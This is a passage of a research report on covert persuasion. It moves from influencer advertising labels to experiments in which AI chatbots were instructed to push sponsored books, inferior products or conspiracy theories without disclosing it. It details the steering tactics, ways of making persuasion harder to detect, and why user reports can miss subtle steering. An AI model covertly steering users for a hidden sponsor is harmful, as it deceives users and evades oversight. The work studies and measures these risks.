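| Brands' editorial posts | No | 45% |
| Other creators' posts | No | 30% |

Most research on native advertising reports only a hit rate, the share of advertisements that people recognize as advertisements. This test also provides false alarm rates, the share of other posts that people mistake for advertisements. If only "definitely" counts as recognition, the hit rate for influencers' advertisements was 54 per cent, while the false alarm rate was 30 per cent for creators' ordinary posts and 51 per cent for reviews. People could therefore distinguish advertisements from ordinary posts to some extent, but they could barely tell a paid recommendation from a sincere one, which is the distinction that matters to someone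 deciding whether to believe the renovator about her heat pump.

The 54 per cent figure is also an average across posts with and without labels. When influencers' advertisements had no label, 49 per cent of people said they were definitely advertisements, slightly fewer than said the same about the reviews.

The test included only four reviews, and 62 per cent of people mistook one of them, which praised products from several brands, for an ad. The other three averaged about 47 per cent, so the gap between hits and false alarms would still be small without it. People were also told to look for advertising, which probably raised both hits and false alarms compared with ordinary scrolling. If a reviewer had a deal that the ASA didn't know about, some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

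Recognition varied widely between advertisements. In one hair video, the influencer repeatedly named the brand and showed its products to the camera; 83 per cent of people recognized it as an advertisement, and labels made no significant difference. Only 30 per cent recognized a set of travel pictures featuring Gap clothes with no visible logo. On average, 66 per cent of people recognized advertisements that named the brand in a voice-over, compared with 47 per cent for those that did not. Such cues can also mislead people. When a creator's unpaid post featured the footballer Neymar, 47 per cent thought it was definitely an advertisement, perhaps because he appears in so many.

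Labels helped modestly. The word "AD" at the start of the caption and the platforms' "paid partnership" label each raised recognition by eight points, to 57 per cent, while "#gifted" left it at 48 per cent. TikTok's "commission paid" label also added about eight points. Recognition with that label was 70 per cent, but MTM tested it only on the four TikTok advertisements, which people recognized about 62 per cent of the time without a label. An Instagram format that lists the brand as joint author had the lowest recognition, at 44 per cent, but the four advertisements that used it averaged only about 38 per cent without a label.

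People familiar with the influencer were somewhat more likely to recognize the advertisement. The differences were largest for three of the eight posts, which 65, 52 and 46 per cent of people familiar with the influencer recognized as advertisements, compared with 56, 41 and 40 per cent of others. In interviews, followers said they noticed when an influencer's videos became more polished than usual or her tone changed. This suggests that familiarity can make a paid post easier to spot. But MTM did not test unpaid posts by the same influencers, so people familiar with them may have been more likely to call any of their posts an advertisement.

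Ershov and colleagues also removed the disclosure hashtags from labelled tweets and showed the tweets to active Twitter users, 34 per cent of whom failed to identify them as sponsored. The hit rate of about two in three is better than the results for newspaper articles, but without a false alarm rate, it may partly reflect a general readiness to call tweets about brands sponsored. The researchers also suspect that influencers label their most commercial-sounding posts and leave the natural-sounding ones unlabelled. If so, people would recognize fewer of the tweets that influencers choose not to label.

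### Celebrities, discount codes and the word "paid"

The ASA's test used many real posts, which differed in many ways. Academic experiments usually vary only one or two features of a single post.

In *Disclosing Instagram Influencer Advertising* (2017), Nathaniel Evans and colleagues showed 237 students an influencer's Instagram post labeled "Paid Ad", "Sponsored" or "SP", or with no label. "Paid Ad" raised recognition of the post as advertising. According to Pergelova and Hachey's *#Sponsored* (2023), it also did better than the other two labels, and more people remembered it. An influencer who writes "SP" could technically comply with a disclosure rule even if followers don't know what the letters mean.

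A label's effect also depends on who posts the message. In the Facebook experiment *This Post Is Sponsored*, Sophie Boerman and colleagues showed people a post from either a celebrity or a brand, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label affected people's use of persuasion knowledge only when the post came from the celebrity. People can recognize a brand's post as promotion without a label, but a celebrity might just like the product. Once people recognized the celebrity's post as advertising, they trusted it less and were less inclined to share or comment on it.

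A discount code can partly make up for a missing sponsorship label. In *How do consumers respond to influencer discount codes?*, Guolan Yang randomly assigned 353 people recruited online to one of four versions of an Instagram page, with or without a code and with or without a sponsorship disclosure. Recognition was high when the page had a disclosure, whether or not it also had a code. Without a disclosure, people who saw a code were significantly more likely to recognize the advertising than people who did not. The code is a bottom-up cue that matters most when there is no disclosure to prompt top-down recognition.

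A promotional code is also a fairly reliable cue, since ordinary customers rarely have one in their own name, and the ASA's reviewers treat it as evidence of advertising. An advertiser who wants to hide a deal can leave out the code, but then loses an easy way to count the sales the influencer generates. That loss doesn't matter to an advertiser who only wants to improve people's opinion of heat pumps, since there are no sales to count.

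### Children and adolescents

The studies described earlier had mixed results for minors. Full disclosure clearly helped in the large study of adolescents, but labels made almost no difference to minors on average in Eisend and colleagues' meta-analysis.

One girl in the 13 to 17 age group told the ASA's researchers that she identifies advertisements by their persuasive language and "overhyping" of products. Among people aged 13 to 24, 57 per cent said influencer advertising tends to be as easy to recognize as advertisements from brands, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 45 to 64. Yet 48 per cent of the younger group also said they find it difficult to tell influencer advertising from genuine reviews. In the recognition test, people of all ages found influencers' advertisements much harder to identify than brands' own.

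These results are a reason to teach advertising literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to deal with advertising. Pergelova and Hachey, drawing on work by Liselot Hudders and others, divide it into three parts. The cognitive part is recognizing an advertisement and its purpose. The moral part is judging whether a form of advertising is fair. The affective part is managing one's emotional response, for instance by staying sceptical of a video that is fun to watch. A lesson on how to spot sponsored posts covers only the cognitive part.

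It is uncertain whether such lessons would work for children. Teaching people about influencer advertising just before they see a post can make them more likely to recognize it as advertising, whether its label is prominent or subtle. The students whom Williams and colleagues taught about intention questions also recognized such a question minutes later. But neither result shows that a child would notice a paid video months after a lesson, while looking for something else on her own phone. Young children may also need a different kind of lesson from teenagers.

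A test of training would also have to include unpaid posts, to show whether pupils had become better at telling paid posts from unpaid ones or only more suspicious. Training might also make them more confident, and Pergelova and Hachey found that overconfident people can fail to resist persuasion even when they know its purpose.

### Whether recognition matters when followers like the influencer

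Pergelova and Hachey used focus groups and a survey to study when people recognize persuasive intent but don't resist it. They identified overconfidence, trust in the influencer, and a sense that she is open about her deals as factors. For example, a follower may know that a home renovator is advertising a heat pump but order it anyway because he believes she would refuse to promote a bad product.

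*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on closeness, combining 1,531 results from 251 papers. Of the factors examined, how strongly followers identified with the influencer and her community had the largest effects on attitudes and on engagement, such as liking and sharing. How informative and enjoyable a post was mattered more for people's intention to buy, and the influencer's communication with followers had the largest effect on actual purchases. Persuasion knowledge and the influencer's credibility accounted for part of these effects.

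Pan and colleagues suggest that people who identify with an influencer favour her as one of their own group and may not evaluate what she recommends. They also cite studies in which influencers who shared personal information and talked with their followers aroused less persuasion knowledge. If both findings hold, the renovator's stories about her plumber make her recommendations more persuasive and followers less likely to question them. But the direction of cause isn't always clear, because some of the underlying studies are surveys. Someone may come to identify with an influencer because they bought several things on her advice and liked them.

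Most of the studies that Pan and colleagues review find that persuasion knowledge weakens an influencer's effect, but some find no significant effect and others find a positive one. The results may differ partly because researchers measure persuasion knowledge differently. Some measure whether people recognize the advertising, and others measure whether they distrust it. People who say they distrust a post will naturally tend to rate it lower.

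Yang found that recognizing a paid post lowered people's trust in the influencer, which in turn worsened their attitudes to the brand. Distrust also followed recognition in the Facebook experiment. As in the studies of native advertising, existing distrust may explain part of this link, because the researchers did not assign recognition at random.

Other results suggest that disclosure does little harm to a well-liked influencer. In a master's thesis, Hakkarainen randomly assigned 446 people to see an Instagram recommendation with or without a clear disclosure and found no difference in attitudes to the advertisement or the brand, at least when the influencer was familiar. According to Queensland University of Technology, its research with the University of Western Australia found that explicit disclosures made an influencer more attractive to followers and raised their intention to buy,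 because a paid partnership indicates that brands want to work with her. Diners similarly seemed to treat a restaurant's labelled listing as a sign of quality.

Research on real accounts is also mixed. Ershov and colleagues cite work in which disclosing sponsorship caused influencers to lose followers, and other work in which it increased engagement for some of them. They also point out a flaw in studies that use labels to decide which posts are paid. If many unlabelled posts are hidden ads, these studies compare disclosed ads with a mix of hidden ads and sincere posts, so their estimates of the effect of payment may be wrong. Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this problem, but participants often see an influencer they have never followed, so they have no relationship that could soften their reaction.

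Age may also make a difference. In the ASA's survey, 43 per cent of people aged 13 to 24 trusted influencers to promote only brands they really believe in, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 45 to 64. The ASA concluded that younger people care less about whether someone is selling to them than about whether they trust that person's opinion. One girl aged 13 to 17 said she looks into a product more when an influencer she knows advertises it, because she trusts the influencer.

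## Whether users notice persuasion by conversational AI

The heat pump manufacturer might instead pay the company that runs a chatbot. A homeowner asks the chatbot which heat pump would suit her house, and it describes three. It gives the manufacturer's model a full paragraph and mentions the draughty hall she complained about last week. It says some owners find the second model noisy, and it gives only the dimensions and price of the third. Every statement may be true. She thanks the chatbot and rings an installer about the first model.

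### Persuasion inside the answer

A paid article or a sponsored search result is a separate item on the page. Readers often miss its label, but they can learn what such items look like and skip them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, argue that a chatbot removes this separation, because the same model answers the question, selects the products and writes the descriptions. When a user has asked for a recommendation, getting one doesn't look out of place.

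A chatbot can also fit its wording to the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of someone who mentions her workplace in one conversation and later asks whom to vote for. ChatGPT may remember her workplace and take it into account when it answers. To study this, the centre had 160 American users put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Few people would make that comparison at home. Only the homeowner saw the chatbot's answer, whereas everyone who opened the heat pump feature saw the same article, so one suspicious reader could have alerted the rest.

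Much of the steering in that answer came from what the chatbot left out. It gave only a price and dimensions for the third heat pump, and she would have needed to know something about that pump already to notice that it deserved more. She had asked the chatbot because she lacked that knowledge.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, discuss undisclosed, personalized advertising by AI chatbots. Many participants in their research indicated that the AI had influenced their decisions. However, people expect advice to influence them, so they may notice its influence without realizing that an advertiser paid for it.

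### Choosing an e-book

Salvi and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on whether people notice a chatbot steering them. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. About three quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so on average these were no better or worse than the others.

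Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of the results without a label.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chat:** the researchers instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored books strongly and never to reveal that it was doing so.
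- **Labelled persuasive chat:** the chatbot pushed the sponsored books just as strongly, but a warning told participants that it would promote some books, and those books carried the word "Sponsored".
- **Subtle persuasive chat:** the researchers instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored books without arousing suspicion, and to keep its descriptions of all the books similar in length.

Between 400 and 404 people used each version. Each chat ran on one of five models, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

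Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and marked the ones that the assistant or search page seemed to favour. "Detection accuracy" is the share of marked books that were sponsored, averaged over all participants. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Marked books that were sponsored, among people who noticed bias | Detection accuracy |
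|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasive chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasive chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first on a search page or in a chat made little difference, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any version, but with only about 80 people for each model in each version, they could have missed moderate ones.

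### Noticing the bias and naming the book

Only 22.3 per cent of people in the persuasive chat reported bias, but four fifths of the books those people marked were sponsored. Low detection accuracy therefore came mainly from people who never suspected the chatbot.

Asking people to name the book also checks their answer to the first question. If someone says yes without having noticed anything, only about one in five of the books they mark will be sponsored. After the search version, 24.4 per cent of the marked books were sponsored, which is close to chance, so most people who reported bias there had probably not spotted the sponsored results.

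This makes it possible to estimate how many people really noticed the promotion. If those who noticed it marked only sponsored books, and everyone else who reported bias marked books at random, then about 17 per cent of people noticed it in the persuasive chat, 34 per cent in the labelled version and 9 per cent in the subtle one. The figure would be about 2 per cent for the neutral chat and less than 1 per cent for the search page.

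The experiment does not give a clean false alarm rate, meaning how often people report bias when there is none, because every version promoted something. A person who reported bias on the search page might have been right about the order of the results. A sixth version that promoted nothing would have provided that rate. The search page and the neutral chat are the closest substitutes, and roughly one person in nine reported bias in each.

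Against that baseline, the persuasion in the subtle chat looks almost undetectable. Reports of bias were only 4 percentage points higher than in the neutral chat, a difference that chance could explain. But people who reported bias in the subtle chat marked sponsored books far more often than those who reported it in the neutral chat, so some of them had noticed real bias.

Salvi and colleagues write that all three persuasive versions influenced users much more often than users detected the influence. The evidence for this is strong for the persuasive chat without labels. Compared with the neutral chat, it changed the choices of at least 34 people in 100. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias, so at least 12 in 100 were influenced without reporting it.

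The evidence is weaker for the subtle chat. In that chat, 40.7 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, but many of them would have done so anyway, as 26.8 per cent did in the neutral chat. The subtle instructions therefore changed the choices of at least 13.9 per cent of people, and about 15 per cent reported bias. Many of the people who followed the steering probably did not notice it, but these totals alone can't prove that.

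### Labels on a chatbot's recommendations

In the labelled version, the researchers warned everyone that the chatbot would promote certain books, yet 60 per cent said afterwards they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not use them to evaluate the chatbot's arguments, much as Williams and colleagues' distracted students did with a sponsor's name.

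The wording of the question is another possible explanation. A participant might have seen the word "Sponsored", understood that the chatbot was promoting the book, and not considered this "bias" because the shop had been open about it. She would be counted as having noticed nothing, so the measure may miss people who recognized the promotion, as questions about "advertising" may do with newspaper readers. It would have helped to ask people directly whether the chatbot had tried to get them to choose a particular book.

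Whatever participants understood, the labels did little to change their choices. With labels, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled persuasive chat, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, so the labels may still offer useful protection. The experiment tested the two versions in separate rounds about three weeks apart, so differences between the people recruited could also have affected the comparison.

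Labels did not make the chatbot less forceful either. It used almost the same tactics with and without them, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or especially relevant. Zomato's users may have drawn a similar conclusion about restaurants without being told.

### How the chatbots steered people

Salvi and colleagues also analysed what the chatbots wrote. Two researchers read sample conversations and listed 11 tactics, six that promote a book and five that make a book less appealing. Three AI models then checked every description for each tactic, and the researchers counted a tactic only when all three found it. The models' labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample that both had coded.

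In the persuasive chat, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Praise that went beyond the catalogue's information, such as an unverifiable claim about a book's reception, was 43 points more common. Demonstrably false praise was rare, at 3 points. The chatbots were less extreme when the researchers told them to be subtle:

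| Difference between sponsored and other books | Persuasive chat | Subtle persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored books more often linked to the user's stated tastes | 65 points | 33 points |
| Other books more often described with caveats or warnings | 55 points | 38 points |
| Other books more often given a flat, minimal description | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra words in the average description of a sponsored book | 67 | 29 |

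The flat descriptions probably became rarer because the researchers had told the subtle chatbots to keep all descriptions about the same length. This removed one of the few cues available to users who don't know the books. They can't tell whether a lukewarm sentence about a novel is fair, but they can see when one book gets a long paragraph and the other four get a line each.

Subtlety also made the chatbots about 20 points less persuasive. Differences in tactics and wording accounted for more than 90 per cent of that gap in the researchers' statistical model. An advertiser who wants to avoid detection therefore has to accept being less persuasive, although in this experiment the subtle chat was still more persuasive than listing sponsored books first.

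The two tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book both made the alternatives less appealing, either by adding caveats or by describing them minimally. Linking the book to the user's tastes came third. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot might have used them more with people who were already easy to persuade. But if the tactics did influence choices, people could protect themselves better by examining how a chatbot describes the options it doesn't favour than by looking for excessive praise.

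### After people learned about the steering

Participants could keep their chosen book or take one dollar instead. They decided once before Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment's purpose and identified the sponsored books, and once afterwards. Before the explanation, 30 to 39 per cent kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences between versions were not significant.

Learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept the book by 1.2 percentage points in the search version, which chance could explain, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, and by 5.0 to 5.2 points in the three persuasive chats. These are percentages of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar. In the persuasive chat without labels, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book, roughly one in six, gave it up, while five people switched from the dollar to the book.

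For the people who gave up their book, the explanation seems to have produced a change of meaning, in which a helpful suggestion became a sales tactic. Most people who had kept the book still wanted it. The offer can't measure how many would have preferred a different book, because the only alternative was a dollar. Everyone also received the offer, including those who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider.

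The drop was 5.0 points in the labelled version too, although those participants had known about the promotion from the start. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that people learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. The explanation also described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which alone might have put some people off their book.

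The steering was hard to detect from people's satisfaction ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their overall experience at 4.16 in the persuasive chat and 3.85 in the search version. They were about equally confident that the book would suit them in both versions.

### How far the e-book results apply

The steering in the persuasive chat was probably easier to notice than a real company would make it. The researchers told the model not to be afraid to be explicit, and 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored book partly as a result. The subtle chat, where detection accuracy was 9.5 per cent, is a better guide to what a careful advertiser could do.

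Participants in the study by Salvi and colleagues had little reason to be on guard. The books cost between 3 and 10 dollars and came from lists of the best titles of the past two decades, so bad advice would have done them little harm. Someone spending thousands on a heat pump might compare several sources and question the chatbot more closely. The study also covered only a single session, and people who use a shopping assistant for months could become more trusting or more suspicious.

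The instructions for the persuasive and subtle chats also told the models that participants had consented to deception and would learn the truth afterwards. A company selling to the public could not honestly include that statement, and without it some models might be less likely to hide their purpose.

### Advisers that recommended something worse

In the e-book experiment, following the chatbot did people almost no harm. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested advice that pointed people towards a worse option, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Their 233 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. The inferior products included one that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription,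 and the inferior ways of handling a quarrel included avoidance and self-blame.

Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with hidden objectives multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight.

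Most people still called those two advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8 and 78.9 per cent did so, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, 86.5 and 75.6 per cent did, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral adviser.

Unlike the e-book experiment, this one included a neutral adviser as a baseline for the ratings. In financial decisions, people were clearly less likely to call a misaligned adviser helpful than the neutral one, so some of them may have sensed something was wrong. In emotional decisions, people called one of the two misaligned advisers helpful almost exactly as often as the neutral one. But helpfulness ratings are only an indirect measure of whether people notice persuasion. A person might notice that an adviser favours one fitness tracker and still find the conversation useful, or dislike the advice without suspecting a motive.

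People can rate a misleading chatbot more highly than an accurate one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for the theory or against it. Those whose chatbot argued for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot argued against it.

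Both groups talked to a persuader, so the ratings don't show how either chatbot compared with a neutral one. But they are a reason not to treat a user's trust as evidence that nobody is misleading her. The kind of persuasion may also affect which models comply. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories but was one of the models that steered shoppers in the e-book experiment.

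### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that someone uses every day has many more chances to persuade them than a shopping assistant they use once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

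Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The experiment varied both how open the persuasion was and how much of it people received. The open conversation guaranteed that people heard the arguments, whereas the covert chatbot waited for an economic policy to come up and so may rarely have argued about one. Someone who used it mainly for recipes and spreadsheets would have encountered little persuasion to detect or resist. The covert chatbot's small effect is therefore as compatible with people noticing nothing as with their noticing the persuasion and resisting it.

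Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is more reassuring about political opinions that people already hold and seldom discuss than about shopping, where users raise the subject themselves, often have no settled preference, and choose minutes later. The e-book chatbots could steer every participant while they were deciding.

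Noticing persuasion does not necessarily prevent it. The AI made its purpose plain in the conversation that produced the 21-point shift, and people changed their minds anyway.

### Signals the user never typed

A chatbot can adapt its arguments to information that the user doesn't know it has. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations in a virtual reality headset with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot these measurements and told it to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

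Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position 25 times out of 47 with sensing and 12 times out of 46 without it. Once participants knew, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the change in their opinions did not show a corresponding drop.

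This could mean disclosure changed what people thought of the persuader more than it changed how persuaded they were. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity may account for some of the change in ratings. With 24 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate drop in persuasion.

In interviews at the end, Wei and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the chatbot was using non-verbal information. The researchers had already told them about the sensors, so the answers can't show how many had noticed unprompted. One participant said he or she knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it", so knowing about the tactic was not enough for that person to recognize it in use.

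People who knew what to look for could nevertheless see the adaptation. In a preliminary test, four researchers who did not know how the chatbot had produced its replies to 63 remarks judged whether each reply seemed adapted to the speaker's emotion. They said yes in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both the signals and instructions to use them, and in 18 of 252 when it had neither.

The judges had a much easier task than someone in a real conversation. The remarks came from moments when the speaker's heart rate was high, and the judges were specialists in human-computer interaction who had been asked about emotion. Participants had at most 50 seconds to answer each argument and saw only one version of it. In the main experiment, the most visible difference was that the chatbot asked fewer questions when it received the signals. Someone in the middle of an argument is unlikely to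 notice this, and even less likely to connect it to her pupils.

### What people believe about AI persuaders

People are still forming their beliefs about how AI persuades. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments on everyday matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking to either an AI or another person, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against their initial view.

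People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought the persuader was an AI. In pilot studies, participants considered AI hard to persuade, and many explained that it either can't hold a real opinion or has a fixed one. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it. Newspaper readers who recognized the Bank of America advertisement as an ad mentally argued against it more. Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to have the opposite effect, perhaps because people can know they are talking to an AI without suspecting that anyone has an interest in changing their minds.

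Telling people about such an interest may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which people were warned before an AI tried to persuade them. Some of the warnings included the AI's specific motives, and others did not. As the title indicates, the intervention offered some protection. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that thinking about motives makes people suspicious.

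This protection can also lead people to resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent and changed how people talked to the chatbot. Because the chatbot's replies were meant to correct these beliefs, the people who became more suspicious were also more likely to keep them.

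## What audience reports can show about covert AI influence

Suppose a regulator suspects that a manufacturer has paid to influence a chatbot's advice on heat pumps. The company that runs the chatbot replies that it asked 1,000 users whether the chatbot had tried to influence them, and only 30 said yes. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many would have said yes if the chatbot had steered all of them, and how many would have said yes if it had steered none.

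### Where laboratories and regulators use reports

When Google DeepMind tests a chatbot for manipulation, it asks people what they thought of the chatbot but doesn't base its scores on their answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the manipulation results that the company released with its Gemini 3 Pro model. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.

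The researchers measured influence by comparing how many people in each group changed their minds or gave up part of a bonus to act on their view. To measure manipulation, they had another language model search the chatbot's replies on public policy for eight tactics. Neither of these main measures required anyone to notice the hidden goal. Participants also rated the chatbot in a questionnaire, including on whether it was balanced and whether its main priority was helping them decide well.

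European law doesn't require the target to notice the manipulation either. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems that are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, covers techniques people are unaware of and ones they notice but cannot resist. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

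Reports can still help reveal that a system is breaking the rules. The European Commission says in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* that chatbot providers should build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release. For some other banned uses, which providers can do less to prevent, it expects them to act if they learn of misuse through a report or in another way. Its example is a customer who uses a general AI system to read employees' emotions at work. The Commission adds that a provider's checks for misuse should not become general monitoring of its customers.

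An employee may well know that her employer is using such a system. Covert persuasion is harder to police through reports because the people who would have to report it haven't noticed it.

### What a report is worth

Call it a flag when someone reports that an item, such as an article or a conversation, was a persuasion attempt. The share of flagged items depends on three quantities: the prevalence *p*, which is the share of items that really are covert persuasion, the hit rate *h* and the false alarm rate *f*. Covert items make up a share *p* of the total, and people flag a share *h* of those. The other items make up 1 − *p*, and people flag a share *f* of those. So:

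flagged share = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If nothing were covert persuasion, the flagged share would be *f*. If everything were, it would be *h*. Prevalence is how far the observed share lies along the way from *f* to *h*:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 items, using the 20 per cent hit rate and 2 per cent false alarm rate from Amazeen's online experiment with news articles.

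| | Half are covert ads | One in ten is | One in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert ads that people flag | 100 of 500 | 20 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Other items that people flag | 10 of 500 | 18 of 900 | about 20 of 990 |
| Flagged share of all items | 11% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Chance that a flagged item is a covert ad | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| Chance that an unflagged item is a covert ad | 45% | 8.3% | 0.8% |

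At these rates, one flag multiplies the odds that an item is a covert ad by *h*/*f*, which is 10. If one item in ten is an ad, a flag raises the chance from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. But when covert ads are rare, a flag is probably wrong, because there are so many more ordinary items that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an item is not an ad. It multiplies the odds that the item is an ad by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), or about 0.82. If one item in ten is an ad, an unflagged item still has an 8.3 per cent chance of being one. If half the items are ads, the chance is 45 per cent. So if a company points out that nobody complained about a conversation, that is almost no evidence that the conversation was free of persuasion.

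### When the estimate breaks down

The formula divides by *h* − *f*, so it magnifies any error in the flagged share more as the two rates get closer. Suppose 400 people each report on one conversation, and half the conversations contain covert persuasion. If *h* is 20 per cent and *f* is 2 per cent, about 11 per cent of people would flag their conversation, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Dividing by 0.18 raises the margin to about 17 points for prevalence, so the estimate would run from 33 to 67 per cent, which is imprecise but still useful.

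The gap was much smaller in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Of the people whose chatbot was instructed to persuade subtly, 14.6 per cent reported bias, compared with 10.7 per cent of those whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first. If these were the hit rate and false alarm rate, a prevalence estimate from 400 people would have a margin of error of about 84 points, so the reports could not rule out any prevalence from zero to 100 per cent. Matching the precision of the first example would take about 9,700 people.

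Even that calculation assumes the evaluator knows both rates exactly. Salvi and colleagues' data are compatible with a gap between the two chatbots anywhere from −2.4 to 10.4 points. If the real gap is zero, people flag the same share of conversations regardless of how many contain persuasion, so no number of reports can show how common persuasion is.

An evaluator can also get a precise answer that is badly wrong. In the example at the start, 3 per cent of the chatbot's users said it had tried to influence them. With a hit rate of 20 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the formula implies that it steered about 6 per cent of them. But if only 3 per cent of the people it steers notice, the same 30 reports imply that it steered everyone. The regulator can't tell from the reports which case is true, and if the hit rate was measured on clumsier persuasion, the formula will underestimate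 how many people a subtle campaign steered.

The hit rate for well-disguised persuasion could easily be that low. Amazeen's 20 per cent came from articles that named their sponsor, and her 2 per cent from the same advertising copy without that label. For an unlabelled advertisement, then, *h* might be barely higher than *f*.

### Why reports can rank systems wrongly

A regulator with limited staff might investigate the chatbots that draw the most reports instead of measuring prevalence. In the e-book experiment, it would have started with the chatbot whose sponsored books were labelled and which the researchers had warned people about. About 40 per cent of that chatbot's users reported bias, compared with 22 per cent for the equally forceful chatbot without labels and 15 per cent for the subtle one. The labels nearly doubled the number of reports but didn't significantly reduce the share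 of people who chose a sponsored book.

User reports of bias would have drawn little attention to the subtle chatbot. The share of its users who reported bias did not differ significantly from the 11.7 per cent on the ordinary search page. Yet 41 per cent of the chatbot's users chose a sponsored book, compared with 22 per cent of search-page users.

Reports distinguished strong from weak persuasion to some extent. The three chatbots instructed to persuade drew the most reports and had the most influence, probably because forceful persuasion is both more effective and easier to notice. But a label or an instruction to be subtle can change how noticeable persuasion is without changing its effect to the same degree, so reports can rank chatbots incorrectly by influence. If a company tested many versions of its chatbot and kept the one that drew the fewest reports, it would favour versions that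 persuade less, but also versions that hide their persuasion better.

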